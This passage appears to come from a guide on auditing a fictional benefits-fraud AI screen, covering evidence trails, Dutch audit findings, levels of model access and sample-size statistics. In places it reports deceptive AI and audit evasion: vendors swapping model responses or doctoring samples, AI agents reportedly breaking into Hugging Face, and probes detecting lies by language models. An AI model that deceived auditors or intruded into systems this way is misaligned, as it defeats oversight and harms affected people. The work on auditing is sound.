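The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is closer to a FRIA. It gives organisations guidance on assessing and documenting an AI system's effects on individuals and society, so it covers affected people in a way that Annex IV does not. Because it is guidance, it does not require anyone to keep discarded test runs or show raw results to an outsider. An agency that says it "followed ISO/IEC 42005" has told the auditor how it organised the assessment, but the auditor still has to ask for the evidence.

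*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, published in 2020 by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, describes a method for companies to audit their own systems before launch. The method has five stages, which are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, such as a map of the people affected, a datasheet for each dataset and an analysis of how the system might fail. The auditors gather these into a file on the system's design history. Some of this has since become law, and Annex IV of the EU AI Act mentions datasheets.

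The method depended on the auditors being insiders. When a document was missing, they could write it with the engineers. An external auditor who did that would be auditing their own work. But Verma and colleagues note that the public and other outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

### Why records made at the time count for more

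A contemporaneous record is one made at the time of the event, such as a log that the test software wrote during the run. Organisations under audit tend to offer a tidier memo written long after the tests it describes. The memo is weaker evidence even if the writer is honest, because the writer already knows the results and what the auditor hopes to read, and people forget unsuccessful attempts.

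Suppose the vendor's memo reads: "We tested the model in March and found no significant difference between groups." The log for March contains four runs, with gaps of 2.6, 2.2, 1.9 and 1.5 points, and the vendor adjusted the model after each of the first three. The memo is not exactly false, but an auditor who saw only the memo would not know to ask whether the vendor made the model fairer or tuned it to one set of test cases. Running the model on cases the vendor had never used would help answer that question.

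Records made at the time are also harder to fake, because different people and machines make them for different purposes. To invent a test supposedly run in March, someone would have to alter the log, the bill for computing time and the messages between engineers so that they all agreed.

Records made at the time can still be wrong, since an engineer can mislabel a file on the day as easily as a year later. Summaries are also useful, because nobody can read 4,000 pages of logs without a guide. The auditor can use a summary to find the relevant logs, but should trust the logs where the two differ.

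### Tracing the 2-point claim back to the rows

To check a figure in an assessment, an auditor traces it back from the sentence to the test report, then to the dataset and its individual rows. In the invented case, the figure is a difference of less than 2 percentage points between the wrongful-flag rates for native-born and foreign-born claimants. Somebody at the agency should be able to name its source. The auditor may get no further than this if an official took the figure from a sales presentation and nobody knows which test produced it.

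Suppose a vendor's test report gives a 1.5-point gap between the rates at which a model flags honest foreign-born and native-born claimants. The auditor needs the underlying counts to check it. The counts show that the model flagged 400 of 8,000 honest native-born claimants and 130 of 2,000 honest foreign-born ones, or 5% and 6.5%, so the arithmetic is right. The report must also use the same model version, flagging threshold and definitions as the agency. The vendor may have grouped people by nationality instead of country of birth, which would put naturalised immigrants in the wrong group. Or it may have compared the share of flags that were wrong instead of the share of honest people flagged. A model can look fair on one measure and unfair on the other.

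The auditor also needs the exact dataset that the vendor used in the test. If the vendor logged the file's hash, a short code that changes whenever anything in the file changes, the auditor can confirm that this is the same file. The auditor also needs to know which claims the vendor left out. The vendor may have dropped claims with incomplete documents, and even this can change the result. Suppose it removed 200 honest foreign-born claimants, of whom the model would have flagged 30. With them included, the model flags 160 of 2,200, or 7.3%. If the native-born rate stays at 5%, the gap is 2.3 points and the agency's claim is false. The dataset may even come from another customer in another country, in which case even a flawless test may provide little evidence about this agency's claimants.

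The raw data has one row per claimant, with the information the model received, its output, the claimant's country of birth, and a finding on whether the claim was honest. The auditor can recalculate both rates from all the rows, then draw a sample and compare it with the original case files. The finding on honesty is usually the least reliable part. Investigators find fraud where they look for it, so some undetected fraudsters are recorded as honest. Investigators also misjudge some honest people, who are then recorded as fraudsters. A few such errors can change the result. If 11 foreign-born claimants whom the model flagged and the file lists as fraudsters were in fact honest, the rate for foreign-born claimants becomes 141 of 2,011 and the gap exceeds 2 points.

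The vendor may also have lawfully deleted the rows. The European Union's amending regulation allows providers and deployers to use specially protected data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to look for bias. They must keep other parties from accessing the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Whether an external auditor counts as one of those other parties is a legal question. Country of birth is not on the protected list, but it can reveal ethnic origin, which is. For a test on disabled claimants, the law may have required the vendor to delete the column that the auditor needs. The vendor can still keep the code and the total counts, and it must keep a note of why it needed the data. With those, an auditor can check the calculation but not the cases behind it.

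If the auditor can't trace a claim all the way back to its evidence, the claim may still be true. The auditor should report it as unsupported and name the step where evidence is missing, because a missing test report is a worse sign than data rows that the vendor had to delete.

Working backwards from the assessment tests only the statements the agency chose to make. To look for omissions, the auditor also has to pick test runs from the log and check whether the assessment reports them. This would reveal the agency's unreported test, in which the model flagged 11% of honest disabled claimants.

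### What auditors found in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) gives an idea of how often such records exist. The court examined algorithms already in use and chose ones that had a large effect on people and that it suspected of careless use, so the results cannot represent the whole Dutch government.

The criteria came from a framework the court published in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework covers governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, and IT management, and includes ethical questions in all four areas. For each algorithm, the auditors answered a list of questions and rated the remaining risk on twelve main elements, such as bias in the data, agreements with suppliers and control over who can change the system. According to the full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), an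 algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one element.

Three of the nine systems passed, all of them technically simple. One assessed whether people were medically fit to drive, one matched traffic fines to addresses, and one sent municipalities signals for checking welfare payments. Three more, for housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses, failed mainly on IT management. The remaining three had problems in several areas: a police system for forecasting crime, a search tool for finding earlier registrations of migrants, and software for judging passport photos.

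Six of the nine organisations could not tell whether only the right staff could access the algorithm and its data or alter the algorithm. The court treats this mainly as a security risk, but it also weakens any later audit, because a change history is poor evidence if an unknown number of people could have changed the model or the history without leaving a trace.

In most cases the organisations had not checked for bias. Some had evaluated their algorithm but kept no adequate record of it. For instance, the agency that ran the pandemic support scheme used its experience from earlier rounds to improve the algorithm, but had not analysed how applications differed from awards, so it could not show whether the algorithm's approvals and the rejections that followed its warnings were justified.

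The court had also selected a system very similar to the invented fraud screen, but found that it was no longer in use. From 2013 to July 2020, the Dutch benefits department used a risk model to choose applications for manual checking. The department stopped using it because it did not meet data protection rules, and the data protection authority found its use of nationality discriminatory. The number of applications the model sent for checking depended on how many staff were free. If the invented agency worked like this, hiring a second caseworker would raise the wrongful-flag rates of both groups, and quite possibly the gap between them, even though the model had not changed. The change history therefore has to include the agency's own settings.

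The state secretary for digitisation asked information and privacy officers in the ministries whether the six algorithms that had failed could stay in use while the organisations fixed them. The officers replied that the risks were sufficiently under control for now. Several of the organisations disputed the findings, and the court called the responses of the police and the migration department worrying.

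For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems and had not weighed the risks of more than half of them. For 35% of the systems in use, nobody knew whether the system worked as well as expected. These figures need careful interpretation because the organisations supplied the information themselves, 167 of the systems were experiments, and about two-thirds served mainly internal purposes such as turning speech into text, where a missing risk assessment may not matter much. The court's more troubling finding is that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. An auditor should therefore also ask for the reasons behind the classification, because a system wrongly labelled low-risk may never get an impact assessment.

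### When the vendor holds the evidence

The agency signs the FRIA, but the vendor has most of the evidence for the 2-point claim. The Act requires the vendor to give the agency only instructions for use and information on the system's performance. The vendor writes its technical documentation for regulators and notified bodies. The 2026 amendments require the vendor to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs from them to comply, but the agency is not a party to that agreement.

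*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) found that many companies had difficulty getting the information they needed for their impact assessments from the developers and vendors of the AI they used. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation that works with companies on privacy, consulted more than 60 companies for the study through a workshop, other meetings and interviews.

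Sometimes the vendor cannot answer. Training datasets may be too large for anyone to know what is in them, and whoever supplied the data may never have disclosed its flaws. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not have received the information. In other cases the vendor refuses to answer for commercial reasons. Sometimes the customer is simply talking to a salesperson or a lawyer who does not understand the question.

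The study shows that the problem is common but not how common, because the companies spoke anonymously and Berrick doesn't count how many had it or how often. Several companies also said vendors had become more forthcoming in recent years. One suggested that customers cite the legal duties in their sector and the damage that silence could do to the vendor's reputation. Berrick doubts this would work everywhere, and a benefits agency with one supplier and a fixed launch date has less leverage than a bank whose regulator expects answers. Some organisations also ask well-known vendors fewer questions, which is understandable, but a vendor's fame does not show whether its system wrongly flags this agency's claimants.

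The government office responsible for Dutch identity data outsourced both the development and the management of its passport software, under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. As a result, the office did not know which variables the software used and could not check whether it still did its job. Nor could the office rule out that the software rejected photos of people of certain nationalities more often. The contract was a large part of the problem. Image recognition is complex, but the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that auditors could often look at the models behind the algorithms it examined and understand in outline how they worked.

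The agency should therefore settle these matters before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. A useful contract would entitle the agency and its auditor to the signed test reports and the row-by-row results, as far as data protection law allows. It would also require the vendor to announce every new version, keep the test data until the audit is over, and name an engineer who can answer questions. Berrick similarly advises companies to ask fewer and better questions, find the technical staff, and consider another supplier if they don't get answers. A vendor may still claim secrecy, which raises separate legal questions.

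If the contract is signed and the vendor won't cooperate, the agency can test the finished model on its own past claims. The results may be better evidence than the vendor's report because they concern the agency's own claimants, but they would not show how the vendor built the model or how many earlier versions failed.

### When part of the assessment is in another document

The amended Article 27(4) lets the agency refer to its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for anything the DPIA already covers. The auditor therefore needs both the FRIA and the DPIA, and has to check whether the DPIA contains what the FRIA relies on it for.

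Suppose that under "specific risks of harm" the agency has written "see section 4 of the DPIA", but section 4 covers only data leaks and staff looking up their neighbours. The agency has not met the requirement, because section 4 omits the risk of a wrongful flag. The auditor should also ask for the DPIA as it stood on the day the agency finished the FRIA, since organisations revise these documents and section 4 may now contain text added later.

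Civil society groups differ in how much this cross-referencing worries them. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights organisations, warns that it could become a shortcut that narrows the FRIA to data protection risks. ECNL, which had recommended cross-references in its own guide, points out that deployers must still assess the effect on fundamental rights. But it adds that organisations do not publish their DPIAs, which in practice do not fully cover fundamental rights.

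In law, a DPIA concerns people's rights and freedoms in general, so a good one could discuss discrimination at length, but the Dutch results suggest that many don't. Seven of the nine algorithms, or the processes around them, had a DPIA, yet most of the organisations had not checked for bias. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but EDRi's worry seems justified, and an auditor should investigate further when a FRIA consists mostly of cross-references.

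### Does all this paperwork help?

Many people who have been audited would object that a list like this one produces little besides documents. Staff learn what auditors want to see and write it, and often neglect the work that the documents describe. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". They also report that developers often regard documentation as optional and a waste of time. Developers who think this way are unlikely to write careful records.

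The Dutch audit partly supports the objection. The seven DPIAs presumably had every heading filled in, but most did not lead anyone to test for bias. The court also complained that organisations too often pointed to their general IT security measures when it asked how they protected a particular algorithm.

However, the objection applies mainly to documents that people write for the auditor. Most items on the list are records that the work produces anyway, such as test logs, version histories, case files and complaints. An agency cannot produce a row-level result file by filling in a form, and the auditor checks both that each item exists and that the items agree with one another. An agency could write a polished FRIA around a figure from a sales presentation, but the auditor's attempt to trace that figure would fail at the first step. Having no records is worse, as the passport office discovered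 when it could not answer a simple question about its own software.

The objection still holds in part, because engineers who know that outsiders will read the test log may try the awkward tests informally first and log only the runs they like. Software that records every run automatically makes this harder, though an engineer can still copy the model to another machine and test it there. Auditors can also avoid creating needless work by starting from the claims and asking only for the records relevant to them. For the agency's three claims, that might mean a few dozen files. An auditor who asks for 400 will probably receive them all but read very few.

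## How much access to the model an auditor needs

To repeat a vendor's test, an auditor has to use the model as well as read about it. Vendors are often reluctant to give outsiders access to their models, and researchers disagree about how much access is enough. These researchers have different systems in mind and disagree about what an audit is for.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. Each type would let an auditor of the invented fraud screen do something different.

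With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. The auditor could run last year's claims through the model and count the flags in each group, or submit the same claim twice with only the postcode changed. To count wrongful flags, the auditor also needs to know which claimants were honest. The auditor can learn this, at least roughly, from the agency's files, but not from any level of access to the model.

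Grey-box access also shows the auditor some of the model's inner workings, such as the score behind each flag. Suppose the model scores every claim from 0 to 100 and flags those that reach 80. It wrongly flags 5% of honest native-born claimants and 6.5% of honest foreign-born ones, and another 1% and 3% score between 75 and 79. If the agency hires a second caseworker and lowers the threshold to 75, the wrongful-flag rates rise to 6% and 9.5%, and the gap grows from 1.5 to 3.5 points. An auditor who saw only the flags would have no warning of this.

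White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input). The auditor can also train a copy further to see what changes. If the fraud screen is a simple table of points, the auditor can read it in an afternoon and might find that it adds 30 points whenever a claimant has recently switched to a foreign bank account. A black-box test on 10,000 past claims would probably miss this rule if it applied to only three of them. If the screen is a large neural network, the auditor needs special tools to make sense of millions of numbers.

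Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, internal test results, deployment details and staff. With it, the auditor might learn that most of the "fraud" cases in the training data came from investigators who had mainly checked foreign-born claimants.

The first three kinds are cumulative, as Brundage and colleagues point out, while outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor can have plenty of one and none of the other. In August 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the researchers could not query the main model involved, which means they worked on site without black-box access to it.

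The term "grey-box" is used in different ways. Brundage and colleagues include access to the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, applies the term to access to logs, prompts and deployment records without the model's weights. Its typical grey-box investigator is an organisation that uses someone else's model, as the benefits agency does. An auditor invited by the agency can normally get what the agency has, but needs the vendor's cooperation for anything deeper. Because the term is ambiguous, an audit report should list what the auditor could see and do instead of just saying that the auditor had "grey-box access".

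The people with the most access to a system do not necessarily know the most about its harms. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a developer's own teams can examine a system most closely, while outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests.

### Audits with less than black-box access

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes several influential audits done without any way to query the model. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the algorithm that the tax administration used to detect childcare allowance fraud. The institute had only tables counting the algorithm's right and wrong decisions for each group, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, an American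 tool for predicting reoffending, using individual records with risk scores that it obtained through a public records request.

The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net had less access in 2023, when it examined the family allowance fund's fraud model. It knew the formula that the model's training had optimised, but it had no real cases and could not query the model, so it built a replica and tested it on invented typical claimants. Testing a replica can reveal a worrying design, but the replica may differ from the real model.

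For the invented agency, a table with four numbers for each group would be enough to recalculate the wrongful-flag rates, but the auditor would have to trust whoever did the counting. Individual records reduce the need for that trust, provided they are complete. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting health insurance coverage, and found that removing a single important field from the records before running them through the model could mislead the auditor. If the agency deletes household income from its files to protect privacy, the auditor may end up measuring how the model treats people with no recorded income.

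Replacing real records with artificial ones that resemble them is risky too. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a summary of the same study, warns that such synthetic data tends to hide disparities. Incomplete data also makes an audit more likely to underestimate them. An auditor with poor data should therefore be more cautious about a result that shows no disparities than about one that does.

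### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about the most advanced AI models. As far as they knew in January 2024, outside auditors of those models had received black-box access and at most a few documents. They worried that this would become the norm and find its way into law. Their case against it has five premises:

1. Nobody can try every input. A claim form with 20 questions and ten possible answers to each allows 10²⁰ different claims. The auditor has to guess which ones are worth trying, and may miss failures that only an unusual input triggers.
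2. The auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately. If the vendor has added a filter that removes some of the model's flags, the auditor sees only the combined result.
3. The results can mislead. They depend on the inputs the auditor chose, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers to it. A system may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased.
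4. Explanations of individual decisions are unreliable. The auditor can change an input and watch the output, but this often fails to identify what caused the decision. When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation tends not to match how it reached that answer.
5. The findings offer little help with repairs. The developer learns that something is wrong but not where, and may only be able to retrain the model on the examples that failed.

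Deeper access helps with all of these. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how the output would change if each input changed slightly. The auditor can use them to move towards an input that makes the system fail, while a black-box auditor has to search mostly by trial and error. Training the model further can bring out harmful abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove. Outside-the-box access helps the auditor choose better tests and trace a problem to the data or decision that caused it.

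White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can collect conversations in which it doesn't pander, but the next conversation may be different. An auditor who can see the activations could try to use them to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the predictions fail, the chatbot probably can't adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could test the fraud screen for country of birth in the same way. Successful predictions would be harder to interpret, because a model can carry information that it doesn't use.

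I would put the five premises to work for a weaker conclusion than the title suggests.

Casper and colleagues show that deeper access allows "substantially more scrutiny". Whether black-box access is enough depends on what the audit has to find out. They also concede that nobody can yet explain in detail how the most advanced systems work, and that researchers often judge methods for interpreting them by intuition. These limits matter less for a small fraud screen that a person can read.

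### A practising auditor's reply

Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who runs the algorithm-auditing firm ORCAA, replied in February 2024 with *Black box auditing is fine*, a post on her blog, mathbabe. She calls all five premises wrong, but she accepts several of them as facts and argues only that they don't matter.

She flatly rejects the premise that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs to try. She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows her how a system treated actual people. This is a good answer for wrongful-flag rates, which depend on the 40,000 claims the agency receives each year rather than the 10²⁰ possible ones. It is less convincing for rare failures, such as the rule about foreign bank accounts that affected three people in 10,000. Her method also suits systems already in use better than new ones, because a new system has not been used on anyone yet and the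 auditor has to run past claims through it.

O'Neil agrees that a black-box auditor can't study a system's parts separately, explain individual decisions reliably or help much with repairs. But she thinks none of this is an auditor's job, and she considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense". In her view, an audit should establish whether a system treats some group badly, and engineers can then look for the cause. An auditor also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest, because it would earn more by finding problems, especially fixable ones.

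On misleading results, O'Neil says an auditor doesn't need to care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a full set of discrimination tests. Suppose the 2,000 honest foreign-born claimants in the vendor's test include 1,000 tenants, of whom the model flags 11%, and 1,000 homeowners, of whom it flags 2%. The overall rate is still 6.5%. If the model flags 5% of native-born people in both groups, the overall gap is 1.5 points, but the gap for tenants is 6 points. A black-box auditor can find the larger gap, but only if they think to test tenants separately.

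A set of tests cannot settle every legal question, though. The Dutch data protection authority objected to the use of nationality in the benefits department's old risk model, and equal error rates would not necessarily have answered that objection. O'Neil also doesn't address the possibility that a developer could adjust the answers to a known test, which is probably the strongest part of Casper and colleagues' case.

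### Do they have the same systems in mind?

Casper and colleagues draw many of their examples from large language models and image recognition, where a strange input can produce a dangerous output that no ordinary user has ever seen, while O'Neil audits systems that make one kind of decision about many people. In *Auditing as policy*, a note for the OECD, O'Neil (2023) wrote that her method works well for a hiring algorithm but less well for ChatGPT or Facebook's newsfeed, which nobody can audit comprehensively. For those systems, she recommends examining serious harms to particular groups, such as eating disorders among teenagers, one at a time.

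The two sides also use "black box" differently. Casper and colleagues define a black-box auditor as one who can only query the system and see its outputs. In her note, O'Neil envisages an auditor who has candidates' records with the score the algorithm gave each person, data on whom managers then interviewed, and help from the company's own data scientists. Casper and colleagues would count much of this as grey-box or outside-the-box access. The audits O'Neil defends don't inspect the model's internals, but they use a good deal of other information.

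Casper and colleagues nearly agree with O'Neil about deployment. They want auditors to have details of how a system is used, and O'Neil's note gives the example of a diabetes risk score that helps a doctor keep a patient well but helps an employer avoid hiring that patient. She returned to the subject in Frazier and O'Neil's *Scaling Laws* (2026), a podcast episode about why a system's harm depends on its context as well as its code.

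The invented fraud screen is the kind of system O'Neil has in mind. For the claim about wrongful-flag rates, she is largely right, and an auditor with the agency's files and black-box access could do most of the checking. Her approach is weak because it relies on data from the organisation under audit. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) cites a study by Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues, which found that a company can hand over a doctored sample that passes a fairness test and that the auditor cannot tell from a genuine one. An auditor of the fraud screen should therefore draw the sample directly from the agency's payment system, or use all the claims instead of a sample.

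Le Merrer and Tredan do not think white-box access solves the problem of dishonesty. A black-box method works on any model, but a white-box method has to suit the particular model and relies on what the company discloses about it. The company can therefore also cheat by misleading the auditor about the model's design. Le Merrer and Tredan would have auditors assume as little as possible beyond black-box access and give them legal means to check each assumption.

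### An experiment with access, queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments testing how much an audit improves with deeper access to a model. They varied, in combination, how much of the model's internals the auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how much computing capacity it had. The auditor was a small neural network, which they call a probe. They trained probes on examples with known answers, then tested them on new examples.

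The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the average prediction a model gives them. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes, and made some fairer than others. Each probe received 4 to 100 queries with the model's responses. At the lowest level of access, a response was just the yes-or-no prediction. Higher levels added the raw score and then the model's three internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

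Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. With larger probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access likely helped so little because the model's outputs already contain the information needed to measure a fairness gap, which is a difference between two averages of those outputs.

These results support O'Neil on fairness gaps, with two qualifications. First, an error of 0.01 to 0.03 is 1 to 3 percentage points, which matters to an agency with a limit of 2 points, though its auditor can use far more than 100 past claims. Second, the experiment compared predictions for everyone in each group, while the wrongful-flag rate covers only honest people. The auditor could not learn who was honest by looking deeper into the model.

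In the second task, the probe submitted a query and had to detect whether a cheating developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to a different input. In the invented case, the auditor might submit a foreign-born claimant's file to the vendor's server, which would secretly return the answer for a similar native-born claimant. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing substitute inputs that changed the prediction but kept the model's confidence about the same.

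They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means the probe always ranks the pair correctly, 0.75 means it does so three times out of four, and 0.50 is no better than chance.

With predictions alone, Goyal and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" looks the same whichever claim it belongs to, so an auditor would have to know the model already to notice that it was wrong. Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing, for an average of about 0.69.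 The probe therefore needed more than predictions to detect cheating, and even with this added access it still missed a lot on average. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did.

The third task was to use probes to detect lies in the replies of four large language models. Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the layer nearest the output. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds.

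The results for fairness gaps and swapped answers come from synthetic data with five features, far fewer than a real benefit claim would have. The probes in those two tasks also learned from more than a thousand models with known answers, which the agency's auditor would not have. A better method might achieve more with the same access. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to documents, logs or training data, so their results have no bearing on whether caseworkers review flags or whether the agency followed its launch rule.

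An auditor can still use these findings to negotiate access. If the vendor refuses to reveal the model's inner workings, the auditor can ask for more queries instead. These may be enough to assess a fairness gap, but they will not establish whether the vendor's answers are genuine.

### Which access supports which evidence

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) start from the evidence an auditor needs. They divide what a developer could disclose into the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the learned weights) and the finished model.

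Training data can reveal careless collection or missing groups. But a developer can produce many different models from the same data, some discriminatory and some not, so an auditor can't tell from the data how the final model behaves. The training procedure can't settle that either, though it shows what the developer was aiming for. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's newsfeed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted emotional content. Cen and Alur think an early audit of the procedure might have made the company justify that choice. At the invented agency, an auditor might discover that the vendor trained the model to maximise the money recovered, which could make it focus on large families because they receive the most.

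The skeleton shows what goes into a system and how its parts fit together. An auditor can use it to check a description, such as the agency's statement that the model uses no data on nationality. Only the finished model provides direct evidence of behaviour, so Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, and sometimes as sufficient. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns how often a tool selects people from different groups, so an auditor with suitable test data may need only black-box access.

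An earlier post by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. A crash test shows what happens to the car but not what the manufacturer knew about the brakes. Cen and Alur likewise accept that black-box tests provide no evidence of a developer's intentions or of whether it followed good practice.

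Cen and Alur are too confident when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the answers really come from the system, and Cen's later experiments with Goyal and Ho show how hard it can be to tell. Cen and Alur do list manipulation as an open problem elsewhere in the paper.

How much access an auditor gets also depends on who bears the burden of proof. The agency gains by handing over as little as possible if the auditor presumes its claim is true until the evidence refutes it, but has a reason to share more if the auditor presumes that the gap exceeds 2 points until the evidence shows otherwise. Cen and Alur leave the choice of presumption to the law and the context. For a voluntary audit before launch, the second seems fairer, since the agency made the claim and has access to most of the evidence.

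The table lists the minimum access an auditor needs to test each kind of claim. Several of the claims require no access to the model.

| Kind of claim | Example | Least access that can test it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the inputs | The model uses no data on nationality | Outside-the-box: the list of input fields | Whether another field, such as postcode, stands in for nationality |
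| Past measurement | In the vendor's test, the gap was 1.5 points | Outside-the-box: the row-by-row results | Whether the rows are genuine and complete |
| Current behaviour | The gap is under 2 points on the agency's own past claims | Black-box, plus records of which claimants were honest | Whether those records are right, and whether the answers are genuine |
| Effect of a setting | The gap stays under 2 points if the agency lowers the threshold | Grey-box: the score for each claim | Whether the agency will use other settings |
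| Genuineness of the answers | The vendor's server returns the model's real responses | Grey-box at least, and preferably white-box | A good deal, since detection is imperfect |
| Absence of a rare failure | No single answer on the form can trigger a flag | White-box, if the model is simple enough to read | Much more if it is a large neural network |
| How the vendor built the model | The vendor tested only one version | Outside-the-box: logs, code and staff | Whether anyone ran tests without logging them |
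| Forecast | The gap will stay under 2 points next year | Black-box, plus recent claims | Whether next year's claimants will be similar |
| Human review | A caseworker reviews every flag | Outside-the-box: staffing plans before launch, case files afterwards | How carefully caseworkers read the files |
| Account of procedure | The agency's rules barred the launch unless the gap was under 2 points | Outside-the-box: dated records and interviews | Whether managers could have waived the rule |
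| Value judgement | The burden on honest claimants is proportionate | Outside-the-box: the facts and reasons behind it | The judgement itself, which no access can settle |

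## Testing how the system treats people

The agency says that its wrongful-flag rates (false positive rates) for native-born and foreign-born claimants differ by less than 2 percentage points. To test this, an auditor runs past claims through the model and compares the share of honest claimants it flags in each group. The number of claims tends to limit such a test more than the depth of access does, as Goyal and colleagues found for fairness gaps. The calculations below assume that the agency's files correctly show who was honest, which they often don't.

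### How many claims the auditor needs

If the model's true rates are 8% for one group and 10% for the other, a test on 100 honest people from each will produce about 8 and 10 wrongful flags, and two or three extra flags by chance could erase the gap or double it. The auditor therefore decides in advance how much risk of error to accept. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size when there is one. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula from *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives the number of people needed in each:

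n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 8% and 10%, the formula gives about 3,200 honest claimants per group. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more people, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Distinguishing 8% from 9%, for example, takes about 12,200 per group.

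### When a test finds no gap

An agency that wants a clean result can easily get one by ordering a small test. If the true rates were 8% in one group and 10% in the other, an auditor testing 500 honest claimants per group would miss the difference about four times out of five. The auditor would then report "no statistically significant difference", and many readers would take this to mean that the model treats both groups alike. But an ordinary significance test can only provide evidence that there is a difference, never that there is none. Halsey (2025) warns biologists against the same mistake in *Saying 'no' with confidence*.

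The agency's claim calls for an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. The auditor presumes that the gap is at least 2 points and gives up that presumption only if the data rule it out. As *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains, the aim is to find out whether any difference is too small to matter in practice, since no test can show that it is exactly zero. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, and accepts the claim only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 points. If both true rates equal p, the formula in Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* comes to this for 80% power:

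n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The largest acceptable gap is d. With p at 8% and d at 2 points, the auditor needs about 3,150 honest claimants per group.

That figure is the best case because it assumes no true difference between the groups, which Penn State's course page *Sample Size and Power* describes as optimistic. If the true rates are 5% and 6.5%, the gap is only half a point inside the limit, and the auditor needs about 27,000 people per group to show that the agency's claim is correct. With four native-born claimants for every foreign-born one, the auditor needs about 18,000 foreign-born claimants. If a fifth of the agency's 40,000 yearly claims come from foreign-born people, reaching that number would still take more than two years. If the true gap were 1 point instead of 1.5, about 6,400 people per group would be enough. An agency that wants to prove that it meets a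 limit should therefore aim to be well inside it.

The vendor's own test, with 8,000 honest native-born claimants and 2,000 honest foreign-born ones, doesn't meet this standard. The 90% interval around its 1.5-point gap runs from about 0.5 to 2.5 points. The interval excludes zero, so the model very probably flags honest foreign-born people more often, but the test doesn't establish that the gap is within the agency's 2-point limit because the interval extends past it.

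Verdicts this close to a limit can also change with a model's numerical settings. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models under different settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic. In one set of comparisons, 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the limit changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did.

### A minority with 400 honest claimants

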